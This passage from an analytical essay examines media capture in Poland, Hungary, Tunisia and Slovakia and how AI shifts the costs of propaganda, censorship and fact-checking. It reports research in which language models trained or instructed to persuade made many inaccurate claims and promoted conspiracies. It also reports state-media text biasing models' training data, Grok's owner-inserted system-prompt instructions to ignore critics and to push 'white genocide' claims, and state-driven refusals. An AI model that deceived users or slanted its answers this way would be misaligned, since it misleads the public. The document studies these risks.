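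The economy and the opposition's campaign are therefore the most likely reasons why these governments lost when they did. Surviving outlets and social media probably allowed an opponent to benefit. Social Europe's *Orbán's propaganda machine lost because Fidesz believed its own story* stresses that the media system was still running at full capacity when it failed, which suggests that capture gives a government a large advantage that a bad enough record can outweigh.

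### Two relapses

Tunisia's state television served the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali until the 2011 revolution. Journalists there then gained real freedom, and an independent broadcasting regulator started work in 2013. On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saïed suspended parliament, and within days he replaced the head of state television. A 2022 decree allows prison terms of up to five years for spreading false news, and up to ten if the target is a public official.

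Tunisia's media freedom lasted about ten years, twice as long as Bianchi and colleagues require, before President Saïed ended it. V-Dem recorded a recovery in Tunisia because elections resumed in 2022. Nord and colleagues call this a "technical" U-turn, since Saïed designed the elections to legitimise his rule and most parties boycotted them. Datasets that count Tunisia after 2021 as a turnaround therefore need careful reading.

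In Slovakia, public television was a mouthpiece for Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar in the 1990s. It became much freer after he lost power in 1998, although politicians still interfered at times. In June 2024 the government of Robert Fico passed a law that abolished the public broadcaster, RTVS, and created STVR to replace it. This ended the director general's term, which should have run until 2027. Parliament elects five of the nine members of the new supervisory council, and the culture minister appoints the other four.

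Fico's coalition needed only an ordinary majority of 78 votes out of 150. EU membership did not stop it, and the European Media Freedom Act's protection for the heads of public broadcasters took effect 13 months too late. The legal technique resembles that of Hungary's law of June 2026, but the two cases differ in what each government was replacing and in who nominates the new council.

### Comparing the cases

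The table lists the two relapses alongside four cases from earlier sections. For Tunisia and Slovakia, the first five columns describe the earlier capture and the recovery from it.

| Case | Length of capture | Reformers' majority | Veto holders | Independent press left | Outside legal anchor | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, public media and regulator | 8 years | Ordinary (248 of 460) | President, Constitutional Tribunal | Strong | EU law | Broadcaster changed without a new law; regulator's members in place until 2028 |
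| Hungary, public media and regulator | 16 years | Two-thirds (141 of 199) | President, until summer 2026 | Small, mostly online | EU law | New laws and leaders; too early to judge conduct |
| South Korea, KBS | About 2 years | Ordinary, plus the presidency | None since June 2025 | Strong | None | New law in 2025; new board missed its deadline |
| Argentina, statistical office | 9 years | None in Congress, and none needed | None | Strong, with private price data | IMF membership | Credible figures since 2016; dispute over method in 2026 |
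| Tunisia, state television | 23 years under Ben Ali | Shifting coalitions | None that could stop Saïed | Weak at first, then lively | None | Free for about 10 years, then recaptured |
| Slovakia, public broadcaster | About 4 years | Three-fifths (93 of 150) | None | Strong | EU entry talks, then membership | Mostly free for about 25 years, then replaced |

Fidesz lost the 2026 election under an electoral system it had designed to keep itself in power (Végh 2026, *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*). Because that system rewards the largest party, it helped Magyar win the two-thirds majority (final seat count in European Center for Populism Studies, *Explaining Hungary's Paradox*) that has made Hungary's reforms so fast.

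Among these cases, the clearest pattern is that repair was faster when the government had a large majority and few others could veto its changes. Hungary's capture lasted twice as long as Poland's, yet Hungary replaced its regulator within months. Argentina repaired its statistical office quickly because the president needed nobody's consent. But neither factor was associated with lasting independence. A government that can repair an institution without anyone else's consent leaves its successors able to capture it in the same way, as Fico did in Slovakia with a much smaller majority than the reformers of 1998 had.

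Independence seems to last longer where ending it would hurt those responsible or be obvious, as it would at Argentina's statistical office. Outside legal constraints probably help too, since Slovakia's broadcaster stayed mostly free for much longer than Tunisia's, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that these constraints may explain little of the difference.

The old rulers lost power in all six cases. Leaving out governments that have never lost it hides what makes capture most durable. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega has held office since 2007, and his government has shut down or silenced opposition parties, independent media and civic groups. By contrast, PiS never limited its opponents' ability to compete, according to Carothers and Carrier, and Fidesz left enough room for Magyar to win. The most plausible sign of durable capture is therefore that a government has closed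 the remaining independent outlets and stopped its strongest rivals from standing in elections. Zambia is an exception, because its government closed opposition newspapers and television networks and arrested its main challenger in 2017, but lost to him in 2021.

Six cases are too few to show which of the five factors matters. If three cases had turned out well and three badly, and five irrelevant factors were each present in three cases, the chance that a given factor would match the good outcomes exactly is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six. The chance that at least one of the five would match is 1 − (19/20)⁵, or about 23%. Someone studying the table could therefore easily find a pattern that means nothing. The sorting of cases into good and bad is also uncertain until Poland and Hungary face another change of government.

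## What AI does to the cost of control and of resistance

The Polish and Hungarian governments lost office while their opponents could still reach voters and independent outlets could still publish damaging stories. How long that stays possible depends partly on what it costs a government to spread its message, watch its critics and buy silence, and what it costs independent newsrooms to gather news and test official claims. AI lowers many of these costs, so its effect on capture depends on which side saves more.

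### Producing political content

Hungary's 2026 campaign is the clearest European case of a governing party using AI-made political videos on a large scale. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Influence*, counted Facebook plays of the main ones. Many came from the National Resistance Movement, a pro-government group whose Hungarian initials, NEM, spell "no". Its cartoon-style video from October 2025 had 28 million plays. A Christmas video, in which a Santa Claus from Magyar's Tisza party gives every generation of a family a harmful present, had 17 million. Fidesz itself published a realistic video in which a girl waits for her father to come home from a war, where soldiers capture and execute him.

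Hungary has 8.1 million registered voters, so these figures include many repeat viewings. The advertisements for the Santa video reached at least 1.9 million different people, which is a better measure of its audience and still a large number.

Most of that reach came from paid promotion, although Meta had stopped selling political advertising in the EU. AI videos got past its filters because they could make a political point through a cartoon or a war scene without showing a party logo. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe tracked this in *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a series of briefs for the European Commission. NEM ran 183 political advertisements after the ban, which cost at least 73 million forints (about €200,000). Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, but often after large audiences had seen them.

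In one constituency near Budapest, a page called "Not Our War" published only AI-generated videos. It had a few hundred followers and ran 380 advertisements. Four videos from this page and a similar one were each played between 182,000 and 210,000 times, in a constituency with about 76,000 voters. The videos benefited the justice minister, the governing party's candidate there.

*Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March 2026, which found that 73% had come across manipulative AI content on social media. Of those, 52% had at some point been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% had mistaken a fake for the truth.

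The videos nevertheless failed to persuade people of their main message. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, according to figures that Political Capital collected. In the March survey, 90% of respondents called the political use of such videos unacceptable. People tend to condemn manipulation when a pollster asks about it, so that figure probably overstates the backlash. The fall in fear of war is stronger evidence because the videos were meant to create that fear.

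The videos may still have affected the vote. Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and Fidesz 36.3%, so the videos could have gained Fidesz several points without anyone noticing. But the campaign does show that Fidesz was not short of content. In the last week its politicians posted about two and a half times as much as Tisza's but received around 3.5 million fewer reactions. Fidesz's side could also already afford to make videos. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz politicians, government agencies and allied media and groups together spent €9.2 million on political advertising on Google and Meta, 87% of the Hungarian total. AI made the videos cheaper and helped them get through the filters, but voters' attention and trust were harder to gain.

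Demény and colleagues suggest that a fake audio recording may have affected Slovakia's 2023 election. Released two days before the vote, it seemed to capture the leader of Progressive Slovakia discussing how to buy votes. The last polls had put Robert Fico's party, Smer, ahead by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and it won by about five. Final polls are often off by that much without any forgery, so the recording's effect remains unknown. A well-timed fake could matter most in a close race, and this one came out during the pre-election silence, when parties and the media had little chance to answer it.

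*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site started using AI partway through its operation, so researchers could compare its articles before and after to measure what AI adds to propaganda. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles word for word from sites such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and changed little more than the source's name. After that date, a language model rewrote the articles with a slant the operators specified. The researchers could date the switch because the published text sometimes included the model's notes, such as a statement that the article was critical of American support for Ukraine.

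After DC Weekly began using AI to rewrite articles, it published 2.4 times as many a day as in its busiest earlier period. It also covered more subjects, because its operators could now take a neutral story from a mainstream outlet and add the slant themselves. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before or after the change. The later articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible.

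Copying and pasting already cost almost nothing, so the increase in volume probably mattered less than the fact that stolen articles no longer looked stolen, which made them harder for readers and search engines to trace. DC Weekly published about 650 articles a week between April and November 2023. For comparison, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people in 2016 to produce almost 1,000 items a week, though much of that was original material.

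OpenAI's account of two operations that it stopped in October 2026 suggests that text was still a small part of the work. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees wrote most of its material and apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT for forged "leaked" documents and audio scripts, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, while their AI-written social media comments drew little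 attention.

OpenAI said the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it sees only what people do with its own models, so its reports miss operators who run freely downloadable models on their own computers. Even so, the conclusion fits DC Weekly and the Hungarian campaign, where the scarce resource was an outlet or a page that people would look at.

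*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people who make political content in India and people who defend against propaganda in Taiwan. It found that AI helped most with working across languages and formats and with evading detection. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk, and they wanted to persuade viewers more than to deceive them.

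An independent newsroom can use the same tools for translation, subtitles and video, and the saving matters more to an outlet with five employees than to a ministry. But the Hungarian opposition got little of its advantage from these tools. Tisza relied on livestreams, long videos and replies in comment sections, and the smaller Democratic Coalition was the only significant opposition user of AI video. A government that already controls distribution probably gains somewhat more from cheap content, because it can show that content to people who did not ask for it.

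### Watching and censoring

Monitoring favours the controller much more clearly. The best measurement comes from China and predates today's language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition systems. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts.

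Places that experienced unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. To test whether the systems reduced protest, the researchers used the weather, which makes protest more or less likely and which officials don't control. Directly comparing places with and without the systems would have been misleading, because police buy them where they expect trouble. Weather that usually encourages protest led to less of it in prefectures where the police already had more of this technology than in other prefectures. AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference, so the result does not just reflect richer or better-run prefectures.

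Two further findings bear on how long such control can last. Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of the new hires had skilled desk jobs. Within two years of a first contract from a police agency in an area with recent unrest, suppliers produced 48.6% more software, including products for ordinary customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers do not believe China's stability rests mainly on AI.

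Facial recognition helps police control crowds, but controlling information requires reading what people write, which language models have made much cheaper. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) reports that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, scanning huge volumes of posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. But when the institute reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors, it found that companies still needed people with the cultural and political judgement that the software lacks.

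Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which AI does the first scan and people decide the ambiguous cases. Chinese internet users write in slang and coded references that even a fluent foreigner may miss. ASPI expects censors to rely less on human reviewers over time, which seems likely because models have quickly become better at reading this kind of language. Carnegie also discusses leaked documents that show Chinese companies selling other countries censorship systems with AI built into several layers, so a government could buy such a system instead of developing its own.

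Running such a system still takes many people. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help with status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes the company as calling the effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

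Poland and Hungary never censored the internet in this way, and EU law and independent courts would have made it difficult. In countries like these, AI could matter more inside captured institutions. Hungary's public broadcaster was prone to leaks because it needed hundreds of employees, and a broadcaster that produced its bulletins with AI would need far fewer. The Chinese police agencies that hired fewer staff after buying facial recognition are a rough parallel.

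A reformer who took over a broadcaster that used AI in place of most of its staff would have few propagandists to dismiss, but she would have to build a newsroom almost from nothing because there would be few journalists to keep. She could change the bulletins on her first day by changing the software's instructions, and her successors could do the same.

People who resist monitoring have gained less from AI than those who monitor them. Users can ask a language model to rephrase a banned message, and propagandists already use AI to evade detection. But censors can train their filters on the rephrased messages and later delete any post they missed, while a writer who misjudges the filter may lose an account or go to prison.

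### Persuading people and correcting beliefs

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, published in 2024, tested more than 8,000 Americans on claims from real foreign propaganda. About 24% agreed with a claim when they had read nothing about it, 47% agreed after reading the original propaganda, and 44% agreed after reading an article written by GPT-3. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could therefore write propaganda almost as persuasive as the original.

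Hackenburg and colleagues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, 2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation with a model moved opinions 41 to 52% further than a written message of about 200 words, and 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The size of the model mattered less than its training and instructions. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it to include a lot of information in its answers raised it by up to 27%. Adapting arguments to the individual added little. A government or party with a modest budget can therefore train an ordinary model further instead of building a large one.

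The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made, and found that the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by almost 16 points on a 100-point scale. A typical conversation in that setup contained more than 20 checkable claims, of which six or seven (about 30%) were inaccurate.

Those errors hurt independent outlets more than captured ones. An independent news site that made six false claims in ten minutes would lose readers and might be sued successfully. A captured broadcaster can accept the errors in exchange for being more persuasive, because its regulator drops nearly all complaints, as Hungary's did.

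*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which about 2,100 Poles talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the weeks before Poland's 2025 presidential election. People who had favoured the other candidate moved about 10 points towards the model's candidate. In a similar American experiment in 2024, Trump supporters moved only about 4 points towards Kamala Harris. The models persuaded mostly with facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. In all three countries studied (Poland, the United States and Canada), models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

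The 10-point effect in the experiment does not mean that a chatbot could have swung the Polish election, even though the margin was less than two points. The participants had agreed to talk about politics with a machine, and few voters would spend several minutes with one that was openly campaigning against their candidate. Similarly, Fox News viewers who were paid to watch CNN went back to Fox afterward.

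AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to those reasons over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true, so in this case the model could persuade people while staying accurate.

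Costello and different colleagues then tested the opposite use. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, and participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy more favourably. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. A later conversation with a corrective model also reversed the increase in belief.

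These experiments suggest that persuasion by AI favours whoever chooses the model's instructions and can get people to talk to it. True claims have an advantage only if somebody requires the model to be accurate. The correction results are encouraging for a restored broadcaster but hard to apply. Halina, the viewer who left TVP for Republika, would probably not discuss her beliefs with a TVP chatbot.

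### Checking official claims

Independent newsrooms gain most from AI when they already have the evidence but lack the time to read it. In 2024 *The New York Times* obtained more than 400 hours of recordings of online meetings held by a network of American activists who disputed the 2020 election result. Speech recognition turned the recordings into about five million words. Language models helped reporters find the relevant passages, which the reporters then checked. At 250 words a minute, one person would need over eight working weeks to read the transcripts once.

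AI can also reveal errors in official statistics that no single document would show. In 2015 the *Los Angeles Times* trained a program on descriptions of crimes and ran it through eight years of police records. The newspaper estimated that the police had recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor ones, and that violent crime had been 7% higher than reported. It had to check samples by hand and correct for the program's mistakes. In Argentina, Alberto Cavallo had earlier shown the value of independent data with a much simpler program that collected supermarket prices.

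In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie to check the expense claims of members of the lower house of Congress for oddities such as improbably expensive meals. In 2017 the volunteers reported several hundred suspicious claims to the chamber, and a few members repaid money. The program found the claims quickly, but only officials could hold members accountable for them.

*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines articles from an influence campaign for signs that a language model wrote them, such as leaked instructions and heavy repetition between supposedly separate texts. Its methods can support an accusation that would otherwise rest on a journalist's impression. But a careful operator will remove leaked instructions before publishing, and newer models make such slips less often than GPT-3 did.

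All of these projects depended on existing records that the checkers could obtain. Hungary's online campaign shows how quickly checkers can lose that access. When Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU, it also closed its public archive of political ads. It now deletes prohibited political ads from its general database, so *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what people had seen. Three Facebook pages promoting the justice minister ran 1,257 ads, of which Meta classified only 45 as political. Journalists still caught many such pages, mostly by watching them as they appeared.

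A language model cannot search a contract that a ministry refuses to release. A government that understands this will resist disclosure more strongly as AI tools improve, and it can use the same tools to search leaked documents for clues to who leaked them. The freedom-of-information request that exposed Orbán's advertising spending became fully useful only after he had lost power. AI is therefore probably most useful for checking a government's conduct after a change of government, when the new leaders can open the archives.

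Restorers could use AI sooner to compare the tone of the same programme under two governments, which is one of the hardest problems in judging their own work. This has required people to watch hundreds of hours of television. A program could transcribe every main evening bulletin since 2015 and mark how each one treated ministers and their opponents, while human coders checked a random sample. If TVP and KRRiT published the archive and the method, PiS and its opponents could each rerun the analysis on the same bulletins, though they would still disagree about what counts as negative coverage.

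### What silence costs after AI

Besley and Prat's model can combine some of these effects. Silencing *n* outlets costs a government *n* × τ × *a*, where τ is the cost of passing one unit of benefit to an outlet and *a* is the value of the audience. Outlets can survive on income from that audience as long as *q* × *a* / *n* is at least *c*, where *q* is the chance of a provable story and *c* is the cost of running an outlet.

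AI can lower *c* by reducing what an outlet spends on translation, editing and production. It can also lower *a*, because when readers get a story from a chatbot's summary instead of visiting the newsroom that reported it, the newsroom earns less from them.

The two changes do not have the same weight. If outlets keep opening until the last one just covers its costs, their number is *q* × *a* / *c*. Putting this into the government's bill gives

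*q* × τ × *a*² / *c*.

The audience's value is squared because it affects the total cost of buying the outlets' silence in two ways. A less valuable audience supports fewer outlets, and each is cheaper to buy. Halving the cost of running an outlet doubles the total, while halving the audience's value cuts it to about a quarter.

The table uses the earlier figures, with *q* at one half, τ at 1.5 and a government that values staying in office at 50. It rounds the number of outlets down to a whole number and excludes outlets that open only to be paid for their silence.

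| Situation | Audience value (*a*) | Cost of an outlet (*c*) | Outlets (*n*) | Price of silence | Can the government pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1 | 5 | 75 | No |
| Costs halve | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 150 | No |
| Audience value halves | 5 | 1 | 2 | 15 | Yes |
| Both halve | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 37.5 | Yes |
| Costs halve, audience value falls 30% | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 73.5 | No |

When both halve, the country still has five outlets, but the government can now afford to silence them all, so counting outlets would not reveal the change. In the last row, halving the costs almost exactly offsets a 30% loss in the audience's value.

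News sites are already losing readers from search. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary above its results, and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the visits that had one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others, so not all of the difference is due to the summary. The Reuters Institute's forecast of media trends for 2026 includes a more direct measure. Data from the analytics company Chartbeat showed that traffic from Google search to hundreds of news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025.

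Search supplies only part of a newsroom's audience. If search brought in a third of the readers and a third of those stopped coming, the value of the audience would fall from 10 to about 8.9. Four outlets could then survive, and silencing them would cost 53, just above what the government in the example can pay. Running costs would have to fall by about a fifth to restore the original balance.

Nobody has measured a comparable saving for investigative newsrooms. AI has cut the cost of rewriting other people's news to almost nothing, as DC Weekly showed, but a site that only rewrites has no damaging story to withhold and does not count towards *n*. The expensive parts of an investigation are finding sources, persuading them to talk, obtaining documents and paying lawyers. Tools for searching large archives reduce some of this work, but nobody has yet reported by how much. On present evidence,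 AI is therefore making it somewhat cheaper to buy silence.

The model may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because a chatbot that draws on many outlets could show Fidesz voters stories from critical papers they never read, if the chatbot's owner allows it. A scandal could then reach more people than before, while the newsroom that uncovered it could earn less.

Income from supporters also makes a news site's revenue less dependent on clicks, since subscribers and donors do not stop paying when a chatbot answers their question about a minister's contracts. But the site may gain fewer subscribers later, because most people who subscribe to a news site have first visited it many times for free.

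## Chatbots as information institutions that can be captured

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a minister took a bribe relies on the answer much as a viewer relies on the evening news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and 1% call AI their main source. Use is highest among the youngest adults (17%) and lowest among the oldest (5%).

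American polls have found similar results. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), a July poll, 4% of adults often got news from chatbots, 15% sometimes did and 61% never did. Eleven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported 2%, 7% and 75%. The apparent doubling may not be a real rise, because the polls came from different organisations. Press Gazette also notes that the Reuters Institute's survey shows no rise in the United States or Britain.

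Chatbots may matter more than these numbers suggest because people use them to judge other sources. About a third of those who get news from chatbots ask them whether a news source is reliable, and this use ranks high in Hungary, Romania and Turkey. Few Hungarians trust the news itself, with trust falling to 17% in 2026, the lowest of 48 countries, as Telex reported. A slanted chatbot used this way could turn people against honest newspapers they have never read.

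Users seldom have a way to notice that a chatbot has been captured. About 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, which would be nearly half of the 9% who use chatbots for news in the countries concerned. People probably overestimate how often they check, since Pew observed that Americans rarely click the links in Google's AI summaries.

A chatbot is captured, like a broadcaster or regulator, when an interest it should inform people about controls its answers while it still appears neutral. That control can come through its training text, government rules, or the owner of the company that runs it.

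### Learning from state media

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its training data, a huge collection that comes mostly from the web. It therefore picks up what people commonly write in each language. A government that controls much of what its country publishes can influence the model without contacting the company that makes it.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this idea in six studies, five of them on China. They collected about 730,000 articles that they could trace to the Chinese state. Most were newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million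 pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the collection. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

The researchers point out that this is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is a little unfair to Wikipedia, since it counts copied passages on one side and only Wikipedia's own pages on the other. When they also searched for copies of Wikipedia text, the ratio was still 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government or news sites, and the rest were on other sites where the text had spread.

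Companies keep their training data secret, so the next study looked for traces of the same text in commercial models. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which they could hardly do unless the phrases were in their training data. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

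To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers used Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies further on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of text had a similar but smaller effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

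One of the journal's reviewers objected that a small model trained almost entirely on propaganda is weak evidence about commercial models, which learn from a vast mixture of text. The researchers largely accept this. Models also give more weight to the text they were trained on last, and the scripted articles came last. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it works in ChatGPT.

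The studies of commercial models are therefore more relevant to ordinary users. Researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers so that nobody could tell them apart by language, and asked nine assistants which answer was more favorable to the Chinese side. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, on questions that had nothing to do with China. In a larger test with a language model as judge, the difference was greater for GPT-4o (84.0%) than for GPT-3.5 (72.6%), so the more capable model did not reduce it. Real questions from Chinese users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

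Some of that difference could exist without any state control, because people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English. The last study therefore compared 37 countries, choosing those where at least 70% of the main language's speakers live there, with about 134 questions on each country's leaders, institutions and politics. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable than answers in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the national language were about the same or slightly harsher.

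This result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Sweden in many other ways. The pattern survived when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison, and it mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the country itself. A general quirk of small languages is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these checks cannot rule out that people in unfree countries praise their governments for reasons other than propaganda, including fear.

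Companies have since replaced the models used in the original audits. *Cross-National Audit*, on the same team's website, repeats the comparison with later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, and finds the same relationship. It leaves out every question that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions, against 2.5% for GPT-5.5. Refusing to discuss a government can benefit it, so leaving out refusals may make the models that refuse most often look fairer than they are.

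Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately used their control of the media to influence LLMs in the past, but predicts that some will now try.

### Hungarian and Polish text

The 37-country audit included both Hungarian and Polish. Hungary and Poland fell in the middle of five press-freedom groups, based on scores from 2022 and 2023, alongside Japan, Greece and Serbia. Its conclusions come from the pattern across all the countries, and each country's position is based on few questions, so the audit is weak evidence about Hungary alone.

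*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence of what models could have learned there. It counts pages from state media sites in FineWeb-2, another public collection for training models, which covers the web from mid-2013 to mid-2024. Of 49.9 million Hungarian pages, 3.1% came from such sites, and 99.8% of those belonged to outlets that the state or its allies controlled. In Chinese the share was only 0.2%, because so much other text exists. Hungary had more non-English state media pages than China did, despite its far smaller population.

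The count probably misses a good deal because it identifies state media by their web addresses, and most of the matching Chinese text had moved to other sites. Something similar very likely happened in Hungary, where the state news agency MTI made its reports free from 2011 and private sites reprinted them.

The Polish data has a different weakness. State media account for 1.5% of the Polish pages, and the dataset labels 99.1% of those state media pages as independent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they applied each outlet's 2025 status to every year, so bulletins from the PiS years carry the same label as those from after the 2023 takeover. A company that used these labels to filter its training data would keep the PiS-era propaganda.

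Waight and colleagues expect influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce online and spoken mainly in one country. Hungary under Orbán met most of these conditions, since ministry press officers told journalists at public television what to stress. This suggests that chatbots' answers to political questions are somewhat more favorable to the Orbán government in Hungarian than in English, though nobody has tested this directly. The effect should be smaller than in Turkmen or Vietnamese, because Telex, 444.hu and other critical sites also published a lot of free text.

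The effect of an election on such a slant is harder to predict. If a model has learned to describe Orbán positively, it now favours the opposition. If it has learned to describe whoever governs Hungary positively, it now favours Magyar. Researchers could test this by asking the model the same questions about both men in Hungarian and in English.

### What governments require

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard for applying these rules requires providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system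 and history, so a company cannot comply by having its model refuse every question on those subjects.

The effect of these rules is hard to isolate because Chinese and American companies also differ in their data and training methods. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, partly addressed this problem by giving the same ten models versions of a request that differed in one detail, such as whether the activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused the version set in China considerably more often. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests that expressed an opinion, even when the people wanted to support the government peacefully.

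Earlier research found that China's human censors similarly tolerate much criticism but delete posts that could lead people to organize. The models were less selective and also refused some plain criticism. A developer gains nothing from tolerating a complaint that the state might find useful, and risks a penalty if it lets through something forbidden. Liu and colleagues show that the refusals follow distinctions that matter to the state, but they cannot show that regulation caused this pattern.

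Refusals are also harder to document than older forms of censorship, because researchers can count deleted posts but only the user sees a refusal. Refusals can cross borders because some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, for anyone to download and run. Every copy includes the restrictions trained into the weights, but not the filters on the company's own service. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of training and filters, but they found the difference between Chinese and foreign topics in downloadable models too.

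The American government has used its purchasing power to influence language models. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only models that meet two standards. Models must be truthful when people ask for facts, and they must be neutral, meaning that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its product. The order does not regulate the private market, and it lets companies comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model. Guidance issued in December 2025 mainly asks suppliers for documents and a way for users to report biased answers.

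A government may reasonably refuse to buy a chatbot that lectures its staff, and the order's two standards are sensible on paper. The problem is who applies them. The order's examples of dogma all come from one side, under diversity, equity and inclusion, so a company can guess which answers will bring complaints. The test used earlier for newspapers was what an outlet would lose by turning on the government. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI now have something to lose, because the Defense Department gave them contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

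It is not known whether the order has changed any model's answers. Companies alter their models for many reasons at once, and users outside government see only the result. Researchers could investigate using Liu and colleagues' method. They would give successive versions of a model the same request about a Republican official and a Democratic one, then look for a sudden change in the answers after July 2025.

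### What an owner can change

The clearest cases of a chatbot reflecting its owner's interests come from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. Musk was then leading Trump's cost-cutting drive in the federal government. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval.

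In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often raised, into answers to unrelated questions. Waight and colleagues cite this episode. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had steered it to the topic, again called the change unauthorised, and started publishing Grok's instructions.

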